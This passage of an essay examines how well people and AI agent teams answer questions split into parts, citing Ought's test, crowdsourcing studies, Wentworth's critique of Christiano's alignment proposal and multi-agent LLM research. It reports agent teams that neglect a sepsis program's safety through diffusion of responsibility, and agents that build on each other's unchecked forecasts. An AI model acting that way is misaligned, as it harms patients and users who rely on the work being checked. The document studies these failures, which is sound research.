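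The weakest-link rule explains why so many true claims failed. Suppose judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, and their mistakes are independent. A true claim whose tree has four steps, about the average here at depth 2, then passes only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With 20 steps it would pass 12% of the time. Ought hopes that deeper trees will eventually handle longer texts and harder claims, but under this rule a deeper tree also needs far more reliable judges. The rule suits a coordinator who mainly fears accepting a false claim, but one deciding whether to keep chip controls also has reason to fear rejecting a true one.

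Ought learned the most from studying why false claims got through. In many trees, a short quotation made a false claim look more than 60% likely, while anyone who had read the full review would have put it below 10%. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and mentioned "slumming brats". Ebert meant that they were immature adults, which is clear from several places in the review, including a mention that one of them is a college graduate. But the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal, and no 200 characters in the review would have corrected the impression.

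Every judge in this example could have reasoned perfectly and still been wrong. The same could easily happen with chips. An outsider who reads how many chips Huawei makes, but not how weak they are, might reasonably think that China is catching up.

Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. By Ought's count, this contributed to eight of the nine false claims that got through at the 50% pass mark. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that people were seeing it, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and missing evidence can't be quoted. Ought suggested letting rebutters write their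 own claims next time.

Judges also rejected some true claims when the evidence for them was indirect. A reviewer may show over two paragraphs that a film is good without writing a sentence that says so. Ought blamed indirect or ambiguous evidence for six of the 12 true claims that judges rejected at the same pass mark.

Ought itself lists most of the test's other weaknesses. Its staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees. Some judges at depth 2 could read more text than judges at depth 1, which makes the extra accuracy at depth 2 even harder to interpret. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who said it had affected them.

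### A bomb plot in slices

Workers in Ought's test only had to check an argument that somebody else had built. Li, Luther and North (2018), in *CrowdIA*, tried to get strangers to build one from raw documents. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay, and had them solve mysteries through a series of five steps:

1. Rate how relevant each document is.
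2. Extract the important facts from the relevant documents.
3. Label each fact with the suspect or place that it concerns and the kind of evidence it provides.
4. Compare the resulting profiles in a knockout tournament.
5. Write up the winner as a story.

Each worker did one step on one "context slice", a small group of documents or facts that mention the same people or places. Software passed the results of each step to the next, and no expert intervened. Every task began with the known facts of the case and the question to answer, so the workers weren't complete outsiders.

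Five workers solved an easy mystery about who had trampled a flowerbed, and 76 solved a murder based on the board game Clue. The third mystery came from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. Its 13 documents were about terrorists planning to set off a bomb, and 135 workers had to name the target. They chose the New Jersey town where the terrorists had stored the explosives. The right answer, the New York Stock Exchange, came second by one vote.

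Li and colleagues traced the mistake to the second step, where nobody extracted the fact that one of the terrorists worked at the stock exchange. The last voters therefore compared the two places without one of the best reasons for choosing the right one. Extra material did much less harm. A document unrelated to the plot got through the first step, but workers dropped it in the third because its contents didn't fit with anything else.

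Preliminary trials showed that how workers pass on their results also matters. In one version, workers drew diagrams linking people and places, and the next workers couldn't follow them. Simple labels from a fixed list worked much better. Li and colleagues think the diagrams reflected too many thoughts that their makers hadn't stated.

They didn't test whether splitting helped. Nobody gave all 13 documents to one person and compared the answers, and they list this as future work.

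A year later, in *Dropping the Baton?*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) returned to the hardest mystery with 325 workers and a version that had 15 documents, five of them deliberately misleading. They wanted to know where the errors came from and how much each worker should see. In one arrangement, every step began with ideal material that the researchers had prepared. In the other three, each step began with whatever the previous workers had produced, and the arrangements differed in whether each worker saw one item, three items or all of them.

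None of the three arrangements that relied on earlier workers found the stock exchange.

| Items each worker saw | Relevant documents kept (of 10) | Facts extracted | Relevant documents ignored during extraction | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 16 | 0 | An apartment in Queens |
| Three | 9 | 12 | 3 | New York State |
| All | 10 | 7 | 5 | Springfield, Virginia |

Workers who saw one document at a time threw out two relevant ones because the texts named terrorists only by alias. The document that explained the aliases had gone to other people. As in the hidden-profile experiments, where each student had different facts about the candidates, the group could lose information it needed even if everyone judged their own piece sensibly.

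Seeing more documents fixed this but caused other problems. Workers who saw three documents or all of them kept the one about the stock exchange, but the next workers, who had to extract facts from long bundles of text, skipped whole documents, including that one. Some also made false connections, and one linked a phone call from the Netherlands to a Dutch passport from a different crime. Two of the three people who rated all 15 documents at once gave meaningless explanations for their ratings.

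Li and colleagues conclude that the right amount of context depends on the task. People who judge whether something is relevant, or which of several candidates is most likely, need to see several items side by side. People who extract facts from long reports do better with one short document. But the researchers ran each arrangement only once, and in some steps only two or three people saw everything.

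They also describe how later workers in the chain may repeat a mistake, make it worse by building on it, or remove it by accident because it doesn't fit. Workers most often trusted what earlier workers had written. One worker wrote that the owner of a carpet shop planned to pick up a "carpet" (actually the explosives), when the owner was the one selling it. When four new pairs of workers wrote up the final story, three of the four stories repeated the mistake.

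At the last step, workers who were given the ideal material wrote a story that connected all six key facts, while workers who were given the chain's real output included only one. So the workers at the end could combine the pieces, and the chain failed mostly because the right pieces didn't reach them. Workers later in the chain sometimes used common sense to fix problems, for instance by reasoning that the target must be near where the terrorists kept the explosives. But they couldn't choose the stock exchange, because nobody had passed it on as an option.

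### Articles that no single person planned

People who each saw only a fragment of the problem have also produced good work. The clearest example is the Knowledge Accelerator, which Nathan Hahn, Aniket Kittur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch presented in 2016. It turned the work of people on Mechanical Turk into articles that answered practical questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, fix a PlayStation 3 that shows a yellow light, or choose day trips from Barcelona.

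In this system, a machine-learning program coordinated the work. Workers gathered small pieces of information from the web, and the program grouped the pieces and assigned new tasks based on what the workers had found. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), the university's own account, describes how each article's structure came from the material. Kittur thought that a manager who sets an outline first and has people fill in the blanks is limited to very simple tasks, because a manager often knows little about the subject at that point.

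The researchers produced articles on 11 questions, at about $100 each. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparable web pages, including the top five Google results and some pages by well-known experts. Travel sites were the exception, and Kittur suggested that this was because travel is such a big business online.

The ratings show that the articles seemed useful, not that their advice was right. Spice also reported no comparison with one competent writer working for the same $100. The questions suited this method, because somebody on the web already knew how to unclog a drain, and five tips from five workers are still useful if one is wrong. A list of known smuggling routes could work the same way, because each route a worker finds adds something, whatever the others find. The bomb plot was different, because the facts about the target meant little until someone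 put them next to the facts about the aliases.

Kittur's view of outlines is hard to reconcile with the advice that a coordinator should decide how to combine answers before collecting them, unless the coordinator treats an early round of answers as exploration. For example, a few workers could look into how chips reach the rival. The coordinator could then write the final subquestions and the rule for combining the answers before seeing the final round.

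### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at splitting up problems and that anyone who has worked in a company should know it. He was criticizing a proposal by another researcher, Paul Christiano, for making AI systems that are more capable than people and still trustworthy. In that proposal, which Wentworth called "The Infinite Bureaucracy", a person with little time answers a hard question by sending subquestions to helpers, who can send subquestions to their own helpers, and so on. AI systems trained to imitate people would fill most of the positions.

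He called the post a deliberately one-sided rant that didn't express his considered opinion, but its argument is worth taking seriously. The argument rests on three kinds of evidence.

The first was Relay. Wentworth had heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating each other's work, and that eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. This account fits the low number of solved puzzles, but the organisers' report shows that at least one chain did build on earlier turns.

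The second was everyday business. An owner may know what a contract should achieve but no law, while their lawyer knows the law but not the business. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two would together. He had seen the same advantage in product designers who could write code. He argues that firms have had strong financial incentives to solve this problem for centuries and still have no general solution. If he is right, coordinators are likely to struggle too, because a minister and an engineer working on chip controls are in much the same position as the owner and the lawyer.

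Wentworth's third point was that a wrong answer can reach the top of a very large tree of helpers because it is persuasive, even if everyone is honest. A few helpers may return a wrong answer that sounds urgent and convincing. The people above them have to choose which answers to pass on, and they will tend to choose the convincing ones. This selection repeats at each level. A coordinator who picks the most striking findings from fifty contractors' reports runs a smaller version of the same risk.

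One commenter, an engineer, argued that ten people can design a more complex device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. The engineer's reason was that "all abstractions are leaky". An abstraction here is a simplified description of one part, meant to let everyone else ignore how that part works, and it leaks when the details turn out to matter to them after all. In the engineer's old job, the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change the software, and a chip problem could disappear once somebody noticed that the customer's real needs were different. The engineer thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

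Splitting up questions about export controls probably causes the same problem. The cheapest way to reduce smuggling might be to allow legal sales of an older chip, but a panel asked only how to catch smugglers would have no reason to suggest it.

### Bad institutions or hard problems

Wei Dai doubted that we can learn much about the proposal from the failures of real institutions. He pointed out that economists' models of why firms exist and why markets waste resources depend on people having different interests. Managers protect their departments, for example, and workers exaggerate their contributions. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the waste in those models would disappear. Christiano's tree would consist of copies of one person, who would have no reason to compete.

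Wentworth replied that much of the difficulty is a lack of information. He had seen plenty of coordination problems even in friendly companies of about twenty people, where nobody was trying to take undue credit. People with the same goal still have to find out what each task requires and how much it matters to the others.

Another commenter supported this with a story from the pandemic. The members of a shared house had spent hours every week negotiating who could do what. They switched to a tax of one dollar for every "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, and the negotiations mostly stopped. The tax saved everyone from having to explain in detail what they stood to gain or lose. It wasn't there to stop cheating, since the housemates trusted each other completely.

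Dai accepted that prices carry information but thought that conflicting interests make the problem worse by giving people a reason to misstate their prices. Dai had other doubts about Christiano's proposal, and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence.

Dai's defence doesn't cover human outsiders, because contractors want to be hired again and specialists like their own field to look important. If Dai is right, splitting should work better among identical AI systems than among people, and researchers have begun to test how well AI systems do it.

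Other critics thought Relay was too small and too hard a test to support such a strong conclusion, and one of its organisers agreed that it settled little about the larger question. Another alignment researcher, who had predicted the result, guessed that on a puzzle of medium difficulty the fifth player might well ignore the first four and just work out the answer. The researcher would have been more optimistic if each player had had thirty minutes. On this view, Relay mostly showed that ten minutes is too short for people who have no practised way of working together.

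Another critic pointed out that companies with hundreds of employees achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth didn't dispute this, but answered that a group can always match its best member by letting that person do all the work, so the real test is whether it can succeed when nobody does a large share. Assembly lines show that some problems can be split that way. But Christiano's proposal requires every part of the AI alignment problem to be like that, so it would fail if there were even one part that people couldn't divide without missing something crucial.

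A coordinator with a question about chip controls doesn't need nearly as much. They can hand out the parts that split well and keep the others, so a few parts that don't split well would slow them down without ruining the exercise.

Wentworth and his critics also disagreed less about small groups than the tone of the post suggests. When a critic asked him to imagine the tree with copies of himself in every position, he said the copies would probably refuse to work in a bureaucracy and would instead form small teams, each working in one room. He expected such a team to do far better than he could alone.

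## Do AI systems divide questions better than people do?

Software developers now routinely build teams of AI agents, often from copies of a single model, so researchers can test Wei Dai's suggestion that such copies would divide a problem among themselves better than people do.

An agent that receives a subtask from another agent is an outsider because it starts with little context beyond the instructions the other agent wrote. It may know a lot about trade policy from its training, but it can't tell why someone wants a count of cooling units in Inner Mongolia unless the instructions explain it, and it often has no way to ask.

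Researchers had language models divide questions before capable agents existed. EleutherAI, a research collective, had the early model GPT-3 break nested functions into simpler ones and combine the results, which raised its accuracy on the easiest version of the task from 2.8% to 22%. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each subquestion in a separate context. The model was somewhat less accurate than when it reasoned in one context, but its written reasoning more faithfully reflected how it reached its answer.

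### A lead and its workers

The usual arrangement today has one lead agent and several workers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the version behind Claude's research feature. The lead plans how to answer the user's question and stores the plan separately, in case its context grows too long and the plan drops out. It then starts workers, typically three to five, and writes a brief for each. The workers search the web at the same time, each in its own context, and send back condensed findings. The lead combines these and decides whether to start more workers. Once it has enough information, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

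Anthropic found that each brief needs an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. Early AI leads wrote short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others ran the same searches as each other on 2025 supply chains. All three had interpreted the brief reasonably. The coordinator asking how many chips a rival "makes" has the same problem, but an AI lead can write fifty such briefs in a minute.

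On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent with worker agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. One of the questions was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This question divides easily by company, but the single agent searched the companies one after another and failed to finish.

Some of the gain came from processing more text. Anthropic's teams of agents used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many as a chat. On a separate test of web searching, token count alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic writes that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem", and that they are poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies between the parts. In its system, the workers can't talk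 to each other, and the lead agent can't redirect them until they finish.

### The same budget, shared out

To separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of doing more of it, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same total budget. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. These are the average scores for single agents and for teams with a lead:

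| Task | One agent | Lead and workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50% |

In the financial tasks, one worker could read news and regulatory filings while another studied the company's accounts and a third looked at its operations. None of them needed the others' findings to start. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. The team assigned one worker to the recipe, another to check an inventory that every worker could already see, and a third to do the only necessary step. Across all tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%.

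Kim and colleagues' most robust result was that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent scored above about 45% on a task. Below 45%, adding agents didn't always raise the score, as the rows for web research and command-line work show. Before dividing a question among agents, a coordinator therefore needs to check how well one agent does alone and whether the parts can be worked on independently.

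A lead who compares the workers' answers seems to help, but by much less than the error "amplification" figures from Kim and colleagues suggest. Single agents failed 53% of the time, teams with a lead 54%, and workers who never communicated, and whose answers a final agent merely strung together, 63%. The isolated workers therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues report that these workers amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead, but those figures are estimates, from the agents' transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how often answers are wrong. Amplification also didn't predict performance once Kim and colleagues had accounted for other differences between teams.

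Teams with strong workers and a weak lead did better on web research than teams with a strong lead and weak workers, for all three companies' models. Flynn's argument implies the opposite, since he thought the person who divides the question was the bottleneck. But the web research questions were already well posed. I don't expect the result to carry over to a question like whether to keep chip controls, where the lead first has to settle what "slowing research" means.

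The budgets were also tiny, at about 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each team member had little room to think. Teams with larger budgets might lose less.

### Identical agents, different facts

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied transcripts from seven popular multi-agent systems, which failed between 41% and 87% of the time. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of results. People who have managed contractors would recognize some of them, such as not asking for clarification and ignoring what a colleague reported. Clearer role descriptions and extra checks improved the results. The failure rates are weak evidence about splitting tasks, because a single agent would have failed at some of the same ones.

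Agents that hold private information have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "delegation without integration", which among the 14 is closest to ignoring another agent's input, and "scope distortion", which is similar to disobeying the task but becomes more acute when the agents are separate.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave AI agents the hidden-profile test that Stasser and Titus had used on students. In one of their 65 tasks, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that the town across the bridge has hotels ready and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Someone with all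 the facts would choose the hill, but the facts that all four agents share make it look like a worse choice.

Across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups whose members each held some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, even after discussion. Li, Naito and Shirado also gave three of the tasks to people. After discussion, people were right 38.5% of the time and agents running on GPT-4.1 were right 23.3% of the time. When given all the facts, people were right 60.4% of the time and the model 73.3%. The model was therefore better than people at reasoning from the facts but worse at getting them from other group members. Three tasks and one model are limited evidence, but direct comparisons between people and AI systems on the same divided problem are rare.

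This counts against Dai's hope. The agents were copies of one model with the same goal, and none of them had anything to gain by keeping quiet. The results fit better with Wentworth's reply to Dai that much of the difficulty is a lack of information.

The agents failed almost entirely because they didn't share their facts. Telling them to share everything raised GPT-4.1's score on the three tasks to only 46.7%. On a set of 18 tasks, the researchers instead added each agent's full set of facts to its opening message, and GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. GPT-4.1 also reached 80% under a lighter rule. For two rounds, each agent had to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong before the group could decide.

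The tasks exaggerate the problem, as they do for people. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65, and the researchers kept only those that its copies usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with just some of them. The tasks also make the remedy look easier than it would be in practice. An agent with eight short facts can pass on all of them, but a worker who has read two hundred web pages has to leave out most of what it read, without knowing which detail would matter when combined with another worker's findings. The workers on the bomb plot left out the stock exchange this way.

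### Eight coders and nobody in charge

A team can also do every part well and neglect something that concerns the whole task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost less than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no program could meet both targets, and the agents had to choose a balance.

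Single agents leaned towards catching sepsis. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave, and using a better model doesn't reliably close the gap.

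Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams less often ran the finished sepsis program on real data, less often noticed that it was missing patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, the teams' average deficit fell from 24 points to about 4 once the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained the gap in only one model.

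Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the stronger models. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's files. Together, these two measures raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The responsible coder alone added 26 points and the document alone 15.

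A lower safety score wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the two goals conflicted and a cheaper program met one of them better. It is more worrying that nobody in particular on the teams chose how to balance the goals. The coders weren't full outsiders, since they knew about both goals and could read the shared files, yet they mostly kept to their own modules. The chip example involves the same sort of choice, about how much risk to accept. If a lead agent divides production, smuggling, research and so on among eight workers and then merges their reports, some level of risk will be built into the answer without anyone having chosen it.

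The study covers only Anthropic's models. It also uses the behaviour of one agent working alone as its standard, which makes sense only if that agent's judgment was good.

### Forecasting questions written by AI

McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews and a team of writers to produce 75 resolvable questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues used AI agents at the company FutureSearch to produce 1,499 in under a week (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026).

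The system started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Agents with web access turned each text into up to seven rough questions, and other agents added dates and precise criteria, which gave 14,073 questions. Further agents then rated how good each question was, whether its wording was ambiguous, and whether an agent could look up the outcome. The system kept only questions with top marks on all three, then removed duplicates. Most of the remaining questions were about topics such as drug approvals, court cases and the number of Atlantic storms.

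The questions came due by the end of 2025. Three AI agents looked up each outcome, and a fourth, running on a different model, stepped in when they disagreed. A human forecaster checked 100 of the results and found four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions had to be annulled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. Human experts who read 149 of the AI-written questions accepted about three quarters, found 17% trivial or dull, and rejected 8% as flawed.

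AI systems can now cheaply write questions that resolve cleanly, but none of the filters checked whether those questions still capture what somebody wanted to know. The experts' ideas about AI risk lost a good deal of their meaning between the interview and the final wording, and a question can lose just as much while becoming perfectly unambiguous.

The researchers also tested splitting directly. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote a few subquestions for other agents to research and forecast. The researchers warned the first agent that these colleagues "don't know the top-level question", which makes them outsiders in the strict sense. A final model then forecast the original question using the subquestions' forecasts and research along with the information it already had.

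Bosse and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Splitting questions into subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly redrew their sample of questions at random, the version with subquestions scored better 94.4% of the time, so the gain is probably real, but it is small.

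The gain is also hard to credit to splitting. The forecasts with subquestions drew on more research, some of it two days newer, and nobody put the same extra effort into the original questions. The study's breakdown of the score also gives reason for doubt. Forecasts with subquestions were better calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happened closer to 30% of the time, but they were slightly worse at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The models tended to overestimate how often the answer would be yes, and a simple statistical correction might have fixed some of that without any subquestions.

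The final model was also warned not to anchor too much on the subquestions' forecasts. This seems wise, because agents can make errors when they build on each other's forecasts. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agent teams forecasting on prediction markets. In one case, a chain of agents ended with a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, an agent gave up a correct minority view when the others criticised it.

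### Where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics is easier for the lead. If a lead sends 10,000 agents to look for a proof of a theorem, a computer can check any proof they write in a formal language.

The check changes which skills the lead needs. If most of the agents duplicated each other's work or followed dead ends, they would waste only computing time. The persuasive wrong answers that worried Wentworth would fail the check. The checker can also verify smaller results one at a time, just as the clicks in Simon's safe confirm each dial separately.

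No such checker exists for strategy. If 10,000 agents investigated the chip controls, the lead agent would have 10,000 reports and only its own judgment for combining them. Some of the parts, such as Huawei's output, could be checked later. The recommendation couldn't be checked in the same way, because nobody can see how the five years would have gone under the other policy.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, success at proving theorems is a poor guide to how well AI teams would handle a strategic question.

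Srinivasan and colleagues also ran consulting tasks, which are closer to strategy. Teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote proposals for clients whose requests ranged from managing a factory's waste to getting around sanctions. With the older model Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's, but the gap was smaller with most newer models. These scores are only another Claude model's ratings of each proposal, on a scale from 1 to 7.

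Anthropic also used a model to grade its research system and found that a single grader agreed with people reasonably well, especially on questions with clear answers. It still used human testers, and they were the ones who noticed that the early agents kept choosing websites built to rank highly in search results over academic papers and other authoritative sources.

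## When does it help that the answerer does not know the purpose?

Fingerprint examiners can go wrong because they know too much, whereas many of the outsiders described so far failed because they knew too little. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Several other examiners checked the match and agreed, and the FBI arrested him.

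Dror, Charlton and Péron used this mistake to test whether examiners judge only what is in front of them (*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, 2006). Charlton ran a British police fingerprint laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, he was so sure that examiners wouldn't change their minds that he urged Dror not to waste his time.

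### Five examiners and a false story

The five examiners had 17 years of experience on average. Each had agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months without knowing when. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each examiner their old pair, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked them to ignore that information and judge the prints.

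One examiner again called the prints a match. Three said they definitely didn't match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

The sample was only five people, and the hint was extremely strong. Examiners also sometimes contradict themselves without any hint. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. But if each of the five had only a 10% chance of changing their mind, four or more would do so about once in 2,000 tries, so the hint almost certainly mattered.

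Not knowing the purpose probably matters much less in ordinary casework. In a second experiment, Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight sets of prints each, with more realistic hints, such as that the suspect had confessed or had a solid alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. That isn't far above 10%, though the figures come from different studies with different prints.

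Other specialists can be influenced in the same way. DNA analysts interpreted the same mixed sample differently if they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines, but describes the research as still at an early stage. Hints seem to matter mainly when the evidence is unclear. In earlier experiments by Dror's group, an emotional story made students more likely to see a match in ambiguous prints but had little effect on their judgments of clear ones.

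### Counting the same evidence twice

Some forensic scientists object that context makes examiners more accurate. A confession is evidence, so an examiner who takes it into account may well be right more often. But if somebody else then combines the examiner's answer with the confession, the confession is counted twice.

Suppose an informant tells the coordinator that a data center in Inner Mongolia is running at full capacity. The coordinator thinks the informant is four times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. Satellite photographs, taken alone, favour full capacity by two to one. Starting from even odds, the two pieces of evidence together give odds of 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%.

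If the image analyst has heard about the informant, they may take that into account and report odds of 8 to 1 themselves. The coordinator, thinking the analyst's opinion is independent, multiplies by four again and gets 32 to 1, or 97%. The information that improves the analyst's answer therefore makes the coordinator's less accurate.

Context can also change how much evidence an examiner requires. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) gives the example of an examiner who unconsciously becomes more willing to declare a match after seeing photographs of murder victims. It also describes a model by William Thompson in which lowering the threshold for a match can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

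### Who knows what, and when

Some forensic laboratories have responded by splitting the work between a case manager, who knows the context and decides what needs testing, and an examiner, who gets only the material to test. The Army's drone crews get some of the same protection because they count boxes without being told what the count would mean.

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023) describes how a Dutch police unit limits what most of its examiners know about a case when it searches its fingerprint database. One examiner knows the case, assesses the quality of each mark and decides how thoroughly to search for it. The others see little more than a case number, a code for the mark and the name of the unit that entered it, and they don't work on cases from their own region.

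An examiner who knows the case is still needed to decide which marks deserve the most effort. If someone commits an assault in an apartment and leaves through the hallway, a bloody print on the hallway wall is better evidence than a print on the inside of the front door, so it gets more effort. An examiner who had both marks but didn't know the case couldn't tell which one deserved more.

An examiner needs the suspect's print, though, and even that can mislead. Crime-scene prints are often smudged or incomplete, and an examiner who has just studied the suspect's clean print may start to see its details in the smudge. Government investigators found circular reasoning in the Mayfield case, and Dror writes in *Biased and Biasing* (2025) that this was partly why the FBI's laboratory moved towards a fixed order of work.

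Under sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) describes a broader version for other experts. Each expert gets only information relevant to the task, starting with the most relevant, most objective and least likely to bias them. A pathologist, for example, would examine the body first.

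Analysts who study satellite images could work the same way. They would write down the number of cooling units and their estimate of power use before seeing Huawei's sales figures, and would hear about the informant last, if at all. If an estimate changed, the coordinator would know which piece of information had changed it.

### Problems without their field

Leaving out the background can also attract different people to a problem. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea to a required accuracy. Isaac Newton, the main scientific adviser, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a very accurate clock. If the rules had required an astronomical method, Harrison would have had no reason to enter.

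Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied a modern equivalent, InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving research problems. The companies' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of these problems, in some cases for years. Of 166 problems from 26 firms, outsiders solved 49, or 29.5%. Solvers didn't know which firm had posted a problem. One laboratory couldn't work out what an unexpected finding meant for the toxicity of something it was studying, and a protein crystallographer solved the problem using methods common in her field.

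Jeppesen and Lakhani also found that people were more likely to win if they considered the problem further outside their own expertise. But each step on a seven-point scale raised the odds of winning by only about 3%, and the statistical evidence weakened when they left out solvers who had worked in teams. Solvers also judged for themselves how far the problem was from their expertise, and firms that had exhausted the usual approaches may have preferred unfamiliar ones.

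Most of these outsiders were not far outside the problem's field. About 65% had doctorates, and people who submitted solutions rated the problem's distance from their own field at 2.9 on average, where 1 meant inside the field and 4 meant at its edge. Nearly three quarters of the winners based their entry at least partly on an existing solution, their own or someone else's. Broadcasting a problem seems to work largely by finding someone who already has most of the answer.

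An outsider has to recognise the problem, which is easier without the jargon. Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues (2013), in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, tried removing the jargon from a question about the immune system. Immune cells build their antibody genes by joining segments from a shared set, with random changes at the joins and elsewhere. Researchers need to work out which segments went into each gene, for hundreds of thousands of genes at a time.

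The researchers described the problem to programmers on the contest site TopCoder without mentioning the biology. The problem involved 100,000 strings of letters, each made of one piece from set A, one from set B and one from set C, with some letters added, deleted or changed. The programmers had to write a program that identified the three original pieces quickly and accurately.

The contest lasted two weeks and offered $6,000 in prizes. Of 733 participants, 122 submitted programs. None was a professional computational biologist, and only five worked in research or the life sciences. Thirty of their programs were more accurate than MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health, which identified 72% of the pieces correctly. Sixteen were also more accurate than idAb, a program written specifically for this problem, which scored 77%. Eight reached 80%, which was close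 to the maximum possible because some genes no longer carried evidence of their origin. On a million sequences, the three fastest programs took 16 seconds, while MegaBLAST took more than four hours.

The people who restated the problem deserve much of the credit. Ramy Arnaout, the scientist behind idAb, wrote the problem statement with two people connected to TopCoder, so the group understood both antibody genes and what programmers need to know. They also built the test data and published the scoring formula. If their simulated genes had differed from real ones in an important way, no contestant could have noticed. At InnoCentive, too, the firms' own scientists wrote the problem statements with the site's staff and set the criteria for success. Lakhani and colleagues disclose that one author worked for TopCoder and another was its paid consultant, but the winning programs are public, so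 anyone can test them.

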